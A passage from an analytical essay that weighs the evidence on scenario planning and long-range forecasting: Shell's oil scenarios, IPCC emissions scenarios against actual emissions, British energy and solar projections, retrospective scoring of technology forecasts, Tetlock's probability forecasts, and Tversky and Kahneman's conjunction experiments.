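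Some of the interviews took place while these events were happening, which makes them better evidence than memories of 1973. But a pair of scenarios such as "friendly" and "hostile" covers nearly every possibility, so it would be expected to include the right answer. The speed of the reaction also has simpler explanations. Shell already held the licence for a large gas field and had long experience of liquefying gas. A company facing the loss of its licences and a threat of prosecution has good reason to settle, with or without scenarios. Vecchiato does not show that ExxonMobil's managers planned without scenarios, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of the company's assets, partners and culture.

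Judgments of the deal have also changed over time. In 2007, industry analysts thought Shell had capitulated and ExxonMobil had defended itself better. Ten years later, Vecchiato called the deal "very foresighted". After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both companies decided to leave and lost their stakes.

### Did scenarios make Shell more successful?

Schwartz wrote that Shell rose from one of the smaller of the seven big oil companies to one of the two largest in the years after the first oil shock. But Shell was already second by sales in 1970, behind the company that became Exxon. Its share of the world's oil and gas production fell from about 10% before the crises of the 1970s to less than 2% by 2013, but that is no fairer a measure of its planning, because producing countries had taken over their oil fields and no planning method could have prevented that.

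A proper test would compare companies that used scenarios with similar ones that did not, and record what each expected and what it built. The Shell evidence covers one company and has no comparison group. Most of the accounts also come from insiders. Wack became a scenario consultant, Jefferson has his own forecasts to defend, and Wilkinson and Kupers both used to work for Shell. Andersson, who writes of the "mythologization" of the scenarios, points out that Shell paid the historians who wrote its corporate history.

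Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team but acknowledged finding "no solid examples of Shell's having anticipated future developments better than other companies". They still believe that scenarios about particular projects or countries led to better decisions, and that the global ones helped indirectly. This is plausible, since a scenario about one refinery or gas field is much easier to connect to a decision, but they offer little evidence that an outsider could check.

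### The reply that prediction was never the aim

Shell's planners usually say that their scenarios should not be judged as forecasts. When executives congratulated the team on getting the 1973 oil shock right, one member recalled replying that they were not forecasters but "personal trainers". Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, insist that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences". In a history of the company's forty years of scenarios (Shell, 2013), Jeremy Bentham, its head of scenarios, called them lenses that make people more sensitive to uncertainty. Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, which a scenario can do even if it never comes true.

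The reply is reasonable but incomplete. The stated purpose of the January 1973 planning book was to help Shell "survive in a wide range of futures", and a company can prepare only for futures its planners have thought of. Wack also wrote of the coming disruption that "we knew it would happen", which is a prediction. Shell's head of scenarios later told EarthSky that the method had helped the company understand the oil price problems of the 1970s in advance. Anyone who counts 1973 as a success for these reasons is judging scenarios by their foresight, and has to count shale gas as a failure by the same test.

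## Emissions and energy scenarios compared with what happened

Climate and energy researchers often say, as Shell's planners could, that their scenarios are not forecasts. But they run these scenarios through computer models and publish figures for each decade, so anyone can check whether the actual figure fell inside the published range.

### Four storylines and 40 scenarios

The most closely studied set is *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. More than 50 authors from 18 countries worked on it. They first built a database of over 400 earlier scenarios, then wrote four *storylines*, short accounts of how population, the economy and technology might develop together. A1 and A2 emphasise economic growth, while B1 and B2 emphasise the environment. The world's regions grow more alike in A1 and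 B1 and develop separately in A2 and B2. The team divided the A1 scenarios into three groups by energy source, which made six groups in all.

| Group | Storyline | World population in 2100 | Total CO2 emissions, 1990–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | Rapid growth, mostly on fossil fuels | 7 billion | High |
| A1B | Rapid growth, with a balance of energy sources | 7 billion | Medium–high |
| A1T | Rapid growth, mostly without fossil fuels | 7 billion | Low |
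| A2 | Self-reliant regions and slower technical change | 15 billion | High |
| B1 | Global solutions to environmental problems | 7 billion | Low |
| B2 | Local solutions to environmental problems | 10.4 billion | Medium–low |

The emissions categories are those used in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020). "High" means more than 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon over the period, and "low" means less than 1,100 billion.

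Six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 scenarios. In 26 of these, teams working on the same storyline shared assumptions about population and economic growth, so the results differ mainly because the teams used different models. The set therefore contains far fewer than 40 separate ideas about the future.

Two rules also limited its breadth. The IPCC told the authors not to include any new climate policy, and they left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, much as Kahn and Wiener had excluded dramatic events from their standard world. They gave no probabilities and said that a scenario chosen to illustrate a storyline was no more or less likely than any other.

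### Schneider's case for probabilities

In 2001 the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, without saying which part of that range was more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people need to know how likely different amounts of warming are before they can decide what to do. Risk depends on both the size of a harm and its probability, and a city deciding how high to build a sea wall needs an estimate of each. Schneider thought experts should estimate these probabilities, because otherwise less qualified people would guess them.

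Treating the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely gives different probabilities depending on whether the reader counts groups or storylines. If the six groups are equally likely, A1FI, the fossil-fuel group and one of the worst cases, has a 17% chance. If the four storylines are equally likely and A1's share is divided evenly among its three groups, A1FI has an 8% chance.

Two of the scenario authors, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, replied in *Nature* the same year. They argued that natural scientists can often base probabilities on repeated measurements, but that society's future happens only once and depends on choices and many linked variables. In their view, probabilities assigned by experts would give a false impression of precision. Emissions also depend partly on what governments do after reading the scenarios, so the probability of a given emissions level is hard to estimate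 in advance.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but planners had attached rough probabilities to scenarios before. The French planner Michel Godet asked experts how likely various events were and used their answers to assign probabilities to scenarios (Hughes 2011, *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*). Schneider kept to his position and in 2005 published *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* with Michael Mastrandrea.

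Later events partly supported Schneider's warning about users. The IPCC had dropped the label "business as usual" after critics objected to it in the 1990 scenarios. But according to *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020), researchers often compared a low-emissions scenario with a very high one, RCP8.5, in ways that could make RCP8.5 look like business as usual. RCP8.5 had no assigned probability, but this use brought it close to a point prediction.

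That still doesn't show that probabilities issued in 2000 would have been accurate. *Reconsidering Paris emissions?* draws the opposite lesson from past emissions. It argues that they have varied enough that researchers should be careful about attaching likelihoods and should use a broad range instead. But readers can still give some scenarios in a broad range more weight than others. If the authors don't state the weights, readers choose their own, often without saying so.

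### Did emissions stay inside the range?

Pedersen and colleagues compared four generations of scenarios with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1990 and 2018. The latest generation included the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines that replaced those of 2000.

| Scenarios | Was the outcome inside the range? | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Not after 2000 | Just above the highest scenario |
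| 1992 | Yes | Near the middle |
| 2000 | Yes | Near the middle |
| SSPs without new climate policy | Yes | Towards the low end since 2010 |

The oldest set had only four scenarios, two of which assumed policies to cut emissions. Its highest was a middle-of-the-road case in which emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020. Pedersen and colleagues put the actual rate at 1.8%, a difference that adds up to less than 4% over 35 years. The scenario was excellent as a point prediction, but the set failed to cover the actual rate because it contained nothing higher.

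Judgments of the later sets have depended on when people made them. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and some researchers argued that even the top of the range was too low. In October 2008 Leggett and Logan, in *Are Carbon Dioxide Emissions Rising More Rapidly Than Expected?*, warned the US Congress that short-term comparisons "miss the mark". They were right to be cautious, because growth fell below 1% a year from 2013 to 2016 and emissions returned to the middle of the ranges. Growth averaged roughly half a percent a year between 2018 and 2025.

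The test is easier than the table suggests because the scenarios of 2000 started from 1990, so their authors already knew much of what had happened in the first ten of the 28 years. The later decades will be the hardest part of the test. Across all the sets, emissions in 2100 range from about 3 billion to 35 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with about 6 billion in 1990. Most of that spread appears later in the century, so a good match in 2018 is weak evidence of which path the world will follow.

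In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the "standard run", which ends in collapse this century, better than runs with advanced technology or deliberate limits on growth. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four runs and found that two runs other than the standard one fitted best, one with more natural resources and one with rapid technical progress. Growth stops in both, but only the first leads to a steep collapse. The runs look much alike during the decades of growth, so data from those decades cannot show whether a collapse will follow.

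### A correct total made of wrong parts

Emissions are the product of four quantities, in a formula known as the *Kaya identity*:

CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of output × CO2 per unit of energy

For small changes, the growth rates add up. If population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy per unit of output falls by 1.5% and CO2 per unit of energy stays the same, emissions grow by about 1.5%. A forecaster who overestimates both income growth and efficiency gains by one point gets the same total.

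Burgess and colleagues used this formula to test scenarios that assumed no new climate policy, taken from the IPCC's 2014 assessment and from the SSPs. Between 2005 and 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the IPCC scenarios and 73% of the SSP scenarios. The main reason was that income per person grew more slowly than projected. Every SSP scenario overestimated this growth in every region of the world, so the SSP range included actual total emissions but not actual income growth, one of the four factors behind them. Population and global energy use per unit of output were both close to the projections.

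The financial crisis of 2008–09 explains nearly all of the income error in rich countries but not in most developing regions, where projected growth was typically one to three percentage points a year too high. Over twelve years, an error of that size makes projected income 13 to 43% too high. For the early years, the SSP modellers relied on forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, which tend to be too high, partly because they underestimate recessions. The main paper on the SSPs appeared in 2017, when the period the scenarios were wrong about was almost over.

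Slower income growth accounts for most of the error in these scenarios up to 2017. The scenarios also left out new climate policies, and governments adopted some, so lower emissions might partly mean that the policies worked. This will matter more as policies grow stronger.

Pedersen's team emphasises the middle of the range and Burgess's team the low end, but much of this difference comes from the scenarios they examined. Pedersen's result rests largely on the 1992 and 2000 sets, while Burgess's team looked only at newer ones. Both found recent emissions towards the bottom of the SSP range. The 83% is a share of the scenarios that modelling teams happened to submit, not a probability, and a team that submitted many similar scenarios would have had more influence on it.

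Regional errors also cancelled out. Pedersen and colleagues found that emissions outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew faster than in the scenarios of 1992 and 2000. Emissions within the OECD followed the bottom of the 1992 range and fell below the 2000 range. This may be partly because factories moved from rich countries to poorer ones, which shifts emissions without changing the world total much. The scenarios would have served a climate modeller who needed only the world total well, but not a government planning power stations in Asia. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, therefore call for regional analyses as well as a wide global range.

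### Britain's energy scenarios

National scenarios are closer to the decisions that governments and companies make. *Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, reviewed twelve British exercises from 1978 to 2002. The first, a government paper, contained a single forecast that its authors said covered "a wide range of possible futures". Environmental groups and researchers responded with scenarios in which demand was much lower. By 1994, one exercise had 18 scenarios.

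Seven of the exercises gave enough detail to compare their figures for primary energy, which is energy before power stations and refineries convert it. Their combined range included the actual trend in demand, but single exercises did worse. In 1995 and 2000 the Department of Trade and Industry varied only economic growth and fossil fuel prices, and demand ended up outside its range. The 1995 projections used $20 a barrel as the high oil price, but the average price passed $90 in 2008. Scenarios from the campaign group Friends of the Earth seemed extreme at the time but came closer to actual demand than the government's 1979 figures.

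Even the combined set missed much of what drove demand and supply. In the 1970s and 1980s, forecasters expected too much coal and too little gas. None of the exercises of the time considered the privatisation of electricity and gas, few paid much attention to the decline of heavy industry, and all twelve assumed steady economic growth. Trutnevyte and colleagues call the growth of gas an "unexpected known", because engineers understood gas power stations well but generally thought gas was too valuable to burn for electricity.

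In 1982 modellers at the University of Birmingham ran a deliberately extreme scenario without nuclear power, and their model used gas instead. Britain kept its nuclear stations, so the scenario was wrong about its main subject, but it drew attention to an option that other forecasters had dismissed.

Even in a large set, most scenarios can miss what happens. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 British scenarios from 2002 to 2009. Final energy demand, the energy that reaches users, fell from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Only one of the scenarios with usable data came close to the 2022 figure. Gharde and colleagues had to estimate the scenarios' 2022 values by drawing a straight line from the starting year to 2050, which overstates 2022 demand in any scenario that expected most of its savings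 early. The recession, the pandemic and the movement of factories abroad also lowered demand, but better efficiency played a large part, and energy modellers could have explored it further.

The scenarios were no better on coal. Every scenario reviewed included coal power in 2022, with or without equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Most scenarios also included large-scale carbon capture by 2022, but no British power station was using it then.

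In February 2026 ten energy researchers, some of whom had helped to shape the field, met to discuss why the scenarios were so narrow. According to the Tyndall Centre's *UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures*, they thought funders and advisers had set limits on the work before any modelling began. They also described a "selective optimism" that favoured some technologies over others and played down changes in how people use energy. Trutnevyte and colleagues had noticed that the scenarios were also narrow because their writers responded to one another. When the government revised its 1978 forecast in response to critics, its new range was much narrower than that of the critics' scenarios.

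There is some evidence that these exercises changed decisions. The Tyndall Centre, a climate research group, included international flights and shipping in its 2005 scenarios when few others did. Gharde and colleagues say this influenced the government's later decision to count them in its limits on national emissions, but they work at the Tyndall Centre, so the claim needs independent support. They also ask whether bolder scenarios about demand would have led Britain to insulate more homes, which nobody can now establish.

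### Solar power

The best-known failure of energy forecasting is its record on solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020.

| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Fastest projection | Less than 6% | Less than 46% |
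| Outcome | 15% | 80% |

Even the fastest projection in the set was far too slow, so a planner who prepared for the full range would still have been unprepared for what happened. Attaching probabilities to the projections would not have helped, because they all erred in the same direction.

Forecasts of solar installation were also too low. The International Energy Agency's 2010 plan for expanding solar power had capacity reaching about 200 gigawatts by 2020. Actual capacity exceeded 700 gigawatts, even though the plan depended on strong government support and was not a cautious central case. Forecasts for British renewables, which include wind and biomass, were a little more accurate. Output grew more than tenfold between 2002 and 2022, faster than in most of the scenarios that Gharde's team reviewed. A few scenarios allowed for growth that rapid, so the error was partly that most of them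 clustered around slower growth.

Modellers were hopeful about carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about new technology in general. They underestimated solar power partly because many models select the cheapest mix of energy sources, and a model that starts with expensive solar panels will include few of them. But panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more. A model that leaves this out, or limits how fast an industry can grow, will project little solar power however many scenarios its users run.

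Underestimating solar power affected other forecasts too. Burgess and colleagues point out that the high-emissions scenarios overestimated the cost of solar power relative to coal, which helps explain why coal use per person rises several-fold in them by 2100. Checking only total non-fossil energy would not have revealed the problem, because the scenarios of 1992 overestimated the total even though modellers were underestimating solar power. In those scenarios, non-fossil energy grows by 2.8 to 4.9% a year, but Pedersen and colleagues found that it grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2017, partly because nuclear power did worse than most scenarios assumed.

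### Do detailed storylines make ranges too narrow?

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines make scenario writers and their readers too confident and the range of projections too narrow. They drew on psychological experiments in which added detail made a story seem more likely. They argued that a vivid account of how the world reaches high emissions makes it harder to think of other ways that could happen. They preferred to start from the outcomes that matter for a decision, consider how many different ways each could come about, and give probabilities where possible.

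Defenders of storylines reply that storylines keep a scenario's assumptions consistent. Population, income and technology affect one another, so varying each separately would produce many combinations that make little sense. The IPCC gave consistency as a purpose of its four storylines. Defenders can also point out that total emissions have stayed inside every range since 1992.

The reply about consistency is sound, but what seems consistent depends on what people currently believe. British forecasters in the 1980s would have judged a scenario inconsistent if its power stations burned large amounts of gas. The reply about total emissions is weaker, because some of the errors behind the total cancelled out. The ranges for gas, solar costs and regional emissions were too narrow, as Morgan and Keith would have expected.

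That does not prove that storylines were the cause. The solar projections came from models, and many of them would have given similar answers without a storyline. The Birmingham scenario without nuclear power even suggests that a specific assumption can widen a range if it makes people consider something they would otherwise ignore.

The IPCC's later scenarios came somewhat closer to Morgan and Keith's proposal. Researchers first chose several levels of warming influence for 2100, of which RCP8.5 was the highest, and developed the SSP storylines separately. One storyline can now lead to several levels of emissions, and several storylines can lead to the same level. The scenarios therefore no longer imply that each outcome has only one possible history, but the storylines and emissions levels still have no probabilities.

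## Hundreds of dated forecasts scored together

Emissions scenarios are easy to check because they give numbers for particular years. Most technology forecasts predict an event, such as the first use of a machine, so a scorer has to decide what counts as the event and how late it can happen and still count. Several researchers have each applied a single set of rules to a large batch of forecasts by many authors, which avoids judging a method by one famous book. The success rates they found for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%, partly because their rules differ.

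### Three studies and their rules

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. They used about 300 forecasts that a consultancy, the Tauri Group, had checked for the US Defense Department. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. Only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference. The success rate was 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). A follow-up with 1,055 forecasts also found that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech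 Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% window to forecasts of ten years or more on a wider range of subjects. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study and chose the documents. Sixteen of them, dating from 1964 to 2000, supplied forecasts, including the RAND survey, *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts specific enough to check and established what had happened for 435. Of these, 152, or 35%, fell inside the window. The team lacked the time or information to settle the other 326. If all of those had failed, the success rate would be 20%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63%. The 35% figure is therefore a good estimate for the full set only if the unchecked forecasts resemble the checked ones.

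Kott and Perconti, senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten Army scientists judged the forecasts, with at least four assigned to each. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, networks and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright's panel had similarly found computing forecasts more accurate than the rest.

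### One weapon under two rules

In 1964 RAND's experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". For a 20-year forecast, Mullins's rule allowed an error of six years either way, so the weapon had to appear between 1978 and 1990. But Mullins's researchers noticed that the bazooka, which fits the description, had appeared in 1942. The prediction therefore missed by 42 years, the largest error in the study, and counted as a failure.

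Kott and Perconti score a prediction only on whether the weapon existed anywhere by the target year. The bazooka did, so the same prediction would score 1, the maximum.

Neither score measures foresight. Predicting a weapon from the Second World War required no foresight in 1964. Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading the forecast, and the experts may well have meant something more advanced.

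Kott and Perconti's rule is stricter about late arrivals. If someone in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it arrived in 2025, the prediction would succeed under Mullins's rule, which allows roughly 2013 to 2027, but fail under theirs. However, their rule is very lenient towards forecasts that come true early, and some of their 81 forecasts were easy. One, from the end of the 1990s, was that computers would be "widely used on the battlefield".

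### Mullins's ranking of methods

Mullins grouped the forecasts by the method used to make them. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last column counts every predicted event that happened, whatever the date. This includes a few, such as the bazooka, that Mullins dropped from some calculations because they happened more than 23 years from the predicted date.

| Method | Forecasts | Inside the window | Happened at any date |
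|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 68% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 70% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 52% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 36% |

It would be easy to conclude that extending a trend beats writing scenarios, but the study is not a fair test of scenarios.

Mullins scored every statement separately, as a point prediction. If a set contains three scenarios with clearly different rates of economic growth and one turns out to be right, the set has covered the outcome, but scoring the rates as three forecasts gives it 33%. Kott and Perconti's pool of forecasts has a similar problem. One author predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while others predicted aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft. Those forecasts could not all come true, but someone who read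 them all would have been ready for either outcome.

The rules also removed much of what distinguishes a scenario from a prediction. Mullins counted statements with "will", "should" or "probably" as predictions but excluded those with "may", "could" or "perhaps", so the sample included scenario writers' statements only where they sounded sure. Mullins also excluded statements of the form "because of X, Y will happen", so the study can't show whether anyone's causal links were right. Kott and Perconti instead rewrote hedged statements as flat predictions. For example, they turned a statement that a technology was possible given enough progress in research into a prediction that it would be available.

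Each method's score also depends on very few documents. Sixty of the 61 expert-opinion forecasts came from the RAND survey of 1964, so the 16% is almost entirely that survey's score. All the forecasts from qualitative trends came from a single NASA report. Among documents using quantitative trends, success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for another NASA report, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst methods in the table. More than half of the scenario forecasts came from *Facing the Future*, a 1979 OECD report, and only 25% of those succeeded. Without that report, the scenario score rises to 37%, almost the same as for models.

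Subject matter alone may explain the low scenario score. Economic forecasts were the least accurate, at about 19%, compared with about 38% for all other subjects. Scenarios supplied 53% of the economic forecasts, so roughly 48 of the 133 scenario forecasts were economic. If those had succeeded at the usual rate for economics and the rest at the usual rate for other subjects, scenarios would have scored about 31%, close to their actual 30%. But economic forecasts may have done badly partly because so many came from scenarios, and the calculation can't separate the two effects. Mullins acknowledges that doing so would take a larger sample.

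A fairer test would give the same questions to people using different methods and score each scenario set as a whole for coverage and sharpness. This would still miss part of the purpose of scenarios. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argued that accuracy "is not necessarily required for a successful forecast". None of the three studies looked at decisions, and none counted important developments the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti considered the second omission a serious limitation because an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not expect.

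### What a guess would have scored

Mullins reports that every method did better than an uninformed guess. The estimate for a guess assumes that each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, counting the target year, so a guess has a 7 in 59 chance of success, or 12%. The average chance over horizons from 1 to 36 years is 21%.

The forecasts from trends, models and scenarios did clearly better than the 21% expected from guessing. Expert opinion scored 17% after Mullins removed the outliers. Mullins still counted it as better than a guess, because he tested only for strong evidence that a method was worse than 21% and found none. The test therefore doesn't show whether expert opinion was better than guessing, worse or the same.

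The same arithmetic casts doubt on Mullins's finding that accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20, but the window grows with the horizon. For a 30-year forecast it is 19 years wide, and a guess would succeed 32% of the time. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as a guess, while the longest-range ones may have done hardly any better. This fits the steep decline that Fye and colleagues found, even though their window grew in the same way.

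Mullins also found that, among predicted events that have happened, long-range forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. This calculation leaves out many of the most over-optimistic predictions, because a machine that has never appeared has no date to compare with the forecast.

### Is it easier to foresee what than when?

The contrast between 14% and 76% suggests that forecasters can predict what will happen but not when. Fye and colleagues concluded something similar about experts. In their sample, expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative methods did best on timing.

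Mullins's data allow a better comparison because the forecasts and the judges stay the same. Of the 435 forecasts, 35% came true inside the window and 57% came true at some date, so about four in ten of the predicted events that happened fell outside a fairly generous window.

But some of that difference is bound to appear, because adding a date can only make a forecast less likely to come true, and the longer a scorer waits, the more events will have happened. To show real skill at foreseeing what will happen, we would need to know how many of the technologies people could have named in 1964 or 1975 have since arrived, and nobody has drawn up such a list.

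Ignoring the date closes about half of the gap between Mullins's 35% and Kott and Perconti's 76%. Partial credit explains very little of the rest, because most of Kott and Perconti's final scores were 0 or 1, and 73% of the forecasts were rated more than half true. A looser definition of arrival and a different choice of subject probably matter more. Kott and Perconti point out that a major weapons programme often takes two decades to go from concept to first use, so an author in the 1990s could predict some of the weapons of 2020 by describing projects that had already begun. Knowing about those projects is useful, but it is easier than knowing what people will invent.

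Mullins's figures also don't support the idea that experts are especially good at foreseeing what will happen. Expert opinion had the lowest success rate, 36%, even when the date didn't matter. But nearly all of those forecasts came from one survey, so this doesn't refute Fye and colleagues either. The safest conclusion is that requiring a date lowers the success rate considerably, but most of the gap between 14% and 76% reflects differences in scorers and samples more than differences in foresight.

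### Muehlhauser's seven reasons for caution

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy but found it hard to learn from. He gave seven reasons why the records of old forecasting exercises are so uninformative.

1. **Many forecasts are too vague to judge.**
2. **Precise forecasts can be hard to check.** A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's researchers found figures for other years but not for 2000, and had to estimate.
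3. **Forecasters rarely gave their confidence as a number.**
4. **There is usually no baseline.** Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used for comparison.
5. **Forecasters had little reason to try hard.** Even the best-known exercises seem to have had no plan for anyone to check the results.
6. **The studies can't show what caused accuracy.** Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so a good score may come from the subject, the people or the period.
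7. **Old exercises may not resemble new ones.** Open Philanthropy's staff made quick forecasts about their own grants, a very different task from a two-year study of the world economy.

Without a baseline, easy predictions can inflate a hit rate. When Luu scored well-known predictors, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

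Muehlhauser's reasons are a strong argument against using these records to rank methods, but a weaker one against long-range forecasting itself, because better design can deal with most of the problems he raises. Forecasters can answer precise questions, state probabilities and agree in advance on how to check the results. They must then wait ten years or more for those results, and Muehlhauser said in 2019 that his foundation would keep making numerical long-range forecasts for that reason.

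### Probability forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and another 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some forecasters were specialists in these subjects, and the others were educated generalists.

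The table gives Brier scores. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The baseline gives every case the same probability, the share of cases in which the event happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Baseline | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
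| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders were less accurate the further ahead they were made, but even at 25 years they were better than the baseline. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had half the baseline's error. On borders, they did no better than the generalists, and error grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. In *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock called the specialists' success on nuclear weapons a surprise, because earlier research had found that experts on world politics could hardly beat well-informed generalists.

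The nuclear forecasts also show that probabilities can make a list much more informative without removing anything from it. The 1988 list of 21 candidates included India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers. But a government deciding where to send inspectors would have learned little from the list alone. At the 25-year horizon, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did declare itself and 9% to the others.

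Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. The success on nuclear weapons rests on three countries and 15 specialists, and Pakistan and North Korea were already obvious candidates in 1997. These results are not evidence that the same people could have predicted a new technology 25 years ahead, since they would have had no list of 21 candidates to choose from.

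Most forecasters who gave an event a probability of 10% or more for the first five years raised it by too little for the later dates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the correct figures. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced error, most of all at 25 years, which suggests that much of their disagreement at that distance was random.

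A nuclear attack could have reversed the ranking of specialists and generalists. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the generalists put it at 13%. No attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, the specialists' combined Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. The two groups' hundred-year forecasts, which run until 2097, hardly differed, at 40% and 42%.

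## How scenarios change people's judgement and decisions

The claim scenario planners care about most is that working through several futures helps people think and choose better. Scoring old forecasts takes decades and cannot test this claim, but experiments can test parts of it in a day by comparing people's judgments with and without a scenario. The experiments so far show that scenarios change judgments, though often not in the way planners intend.

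### A story can seem likelier than its ending

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely.

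Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, found the same pattern with a question about oil and another they put to students in Canada. The table gives geometric means, which are averages that limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet break in relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations: 0.47% |
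| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone imagining a large fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices. If so, a story raises an estimate most when it supplies a cause that readers would not have thought of themselves, which is what scenario writers try to do.

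Nobody in these experiments saw both versions, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory estimates. Some may also have taken the mention of Poland as a hint that an invasion was likely. That would make the error more understandable, but people who read a scenario at work are in the same position, because they see only the route to an outcome that the writer chose.

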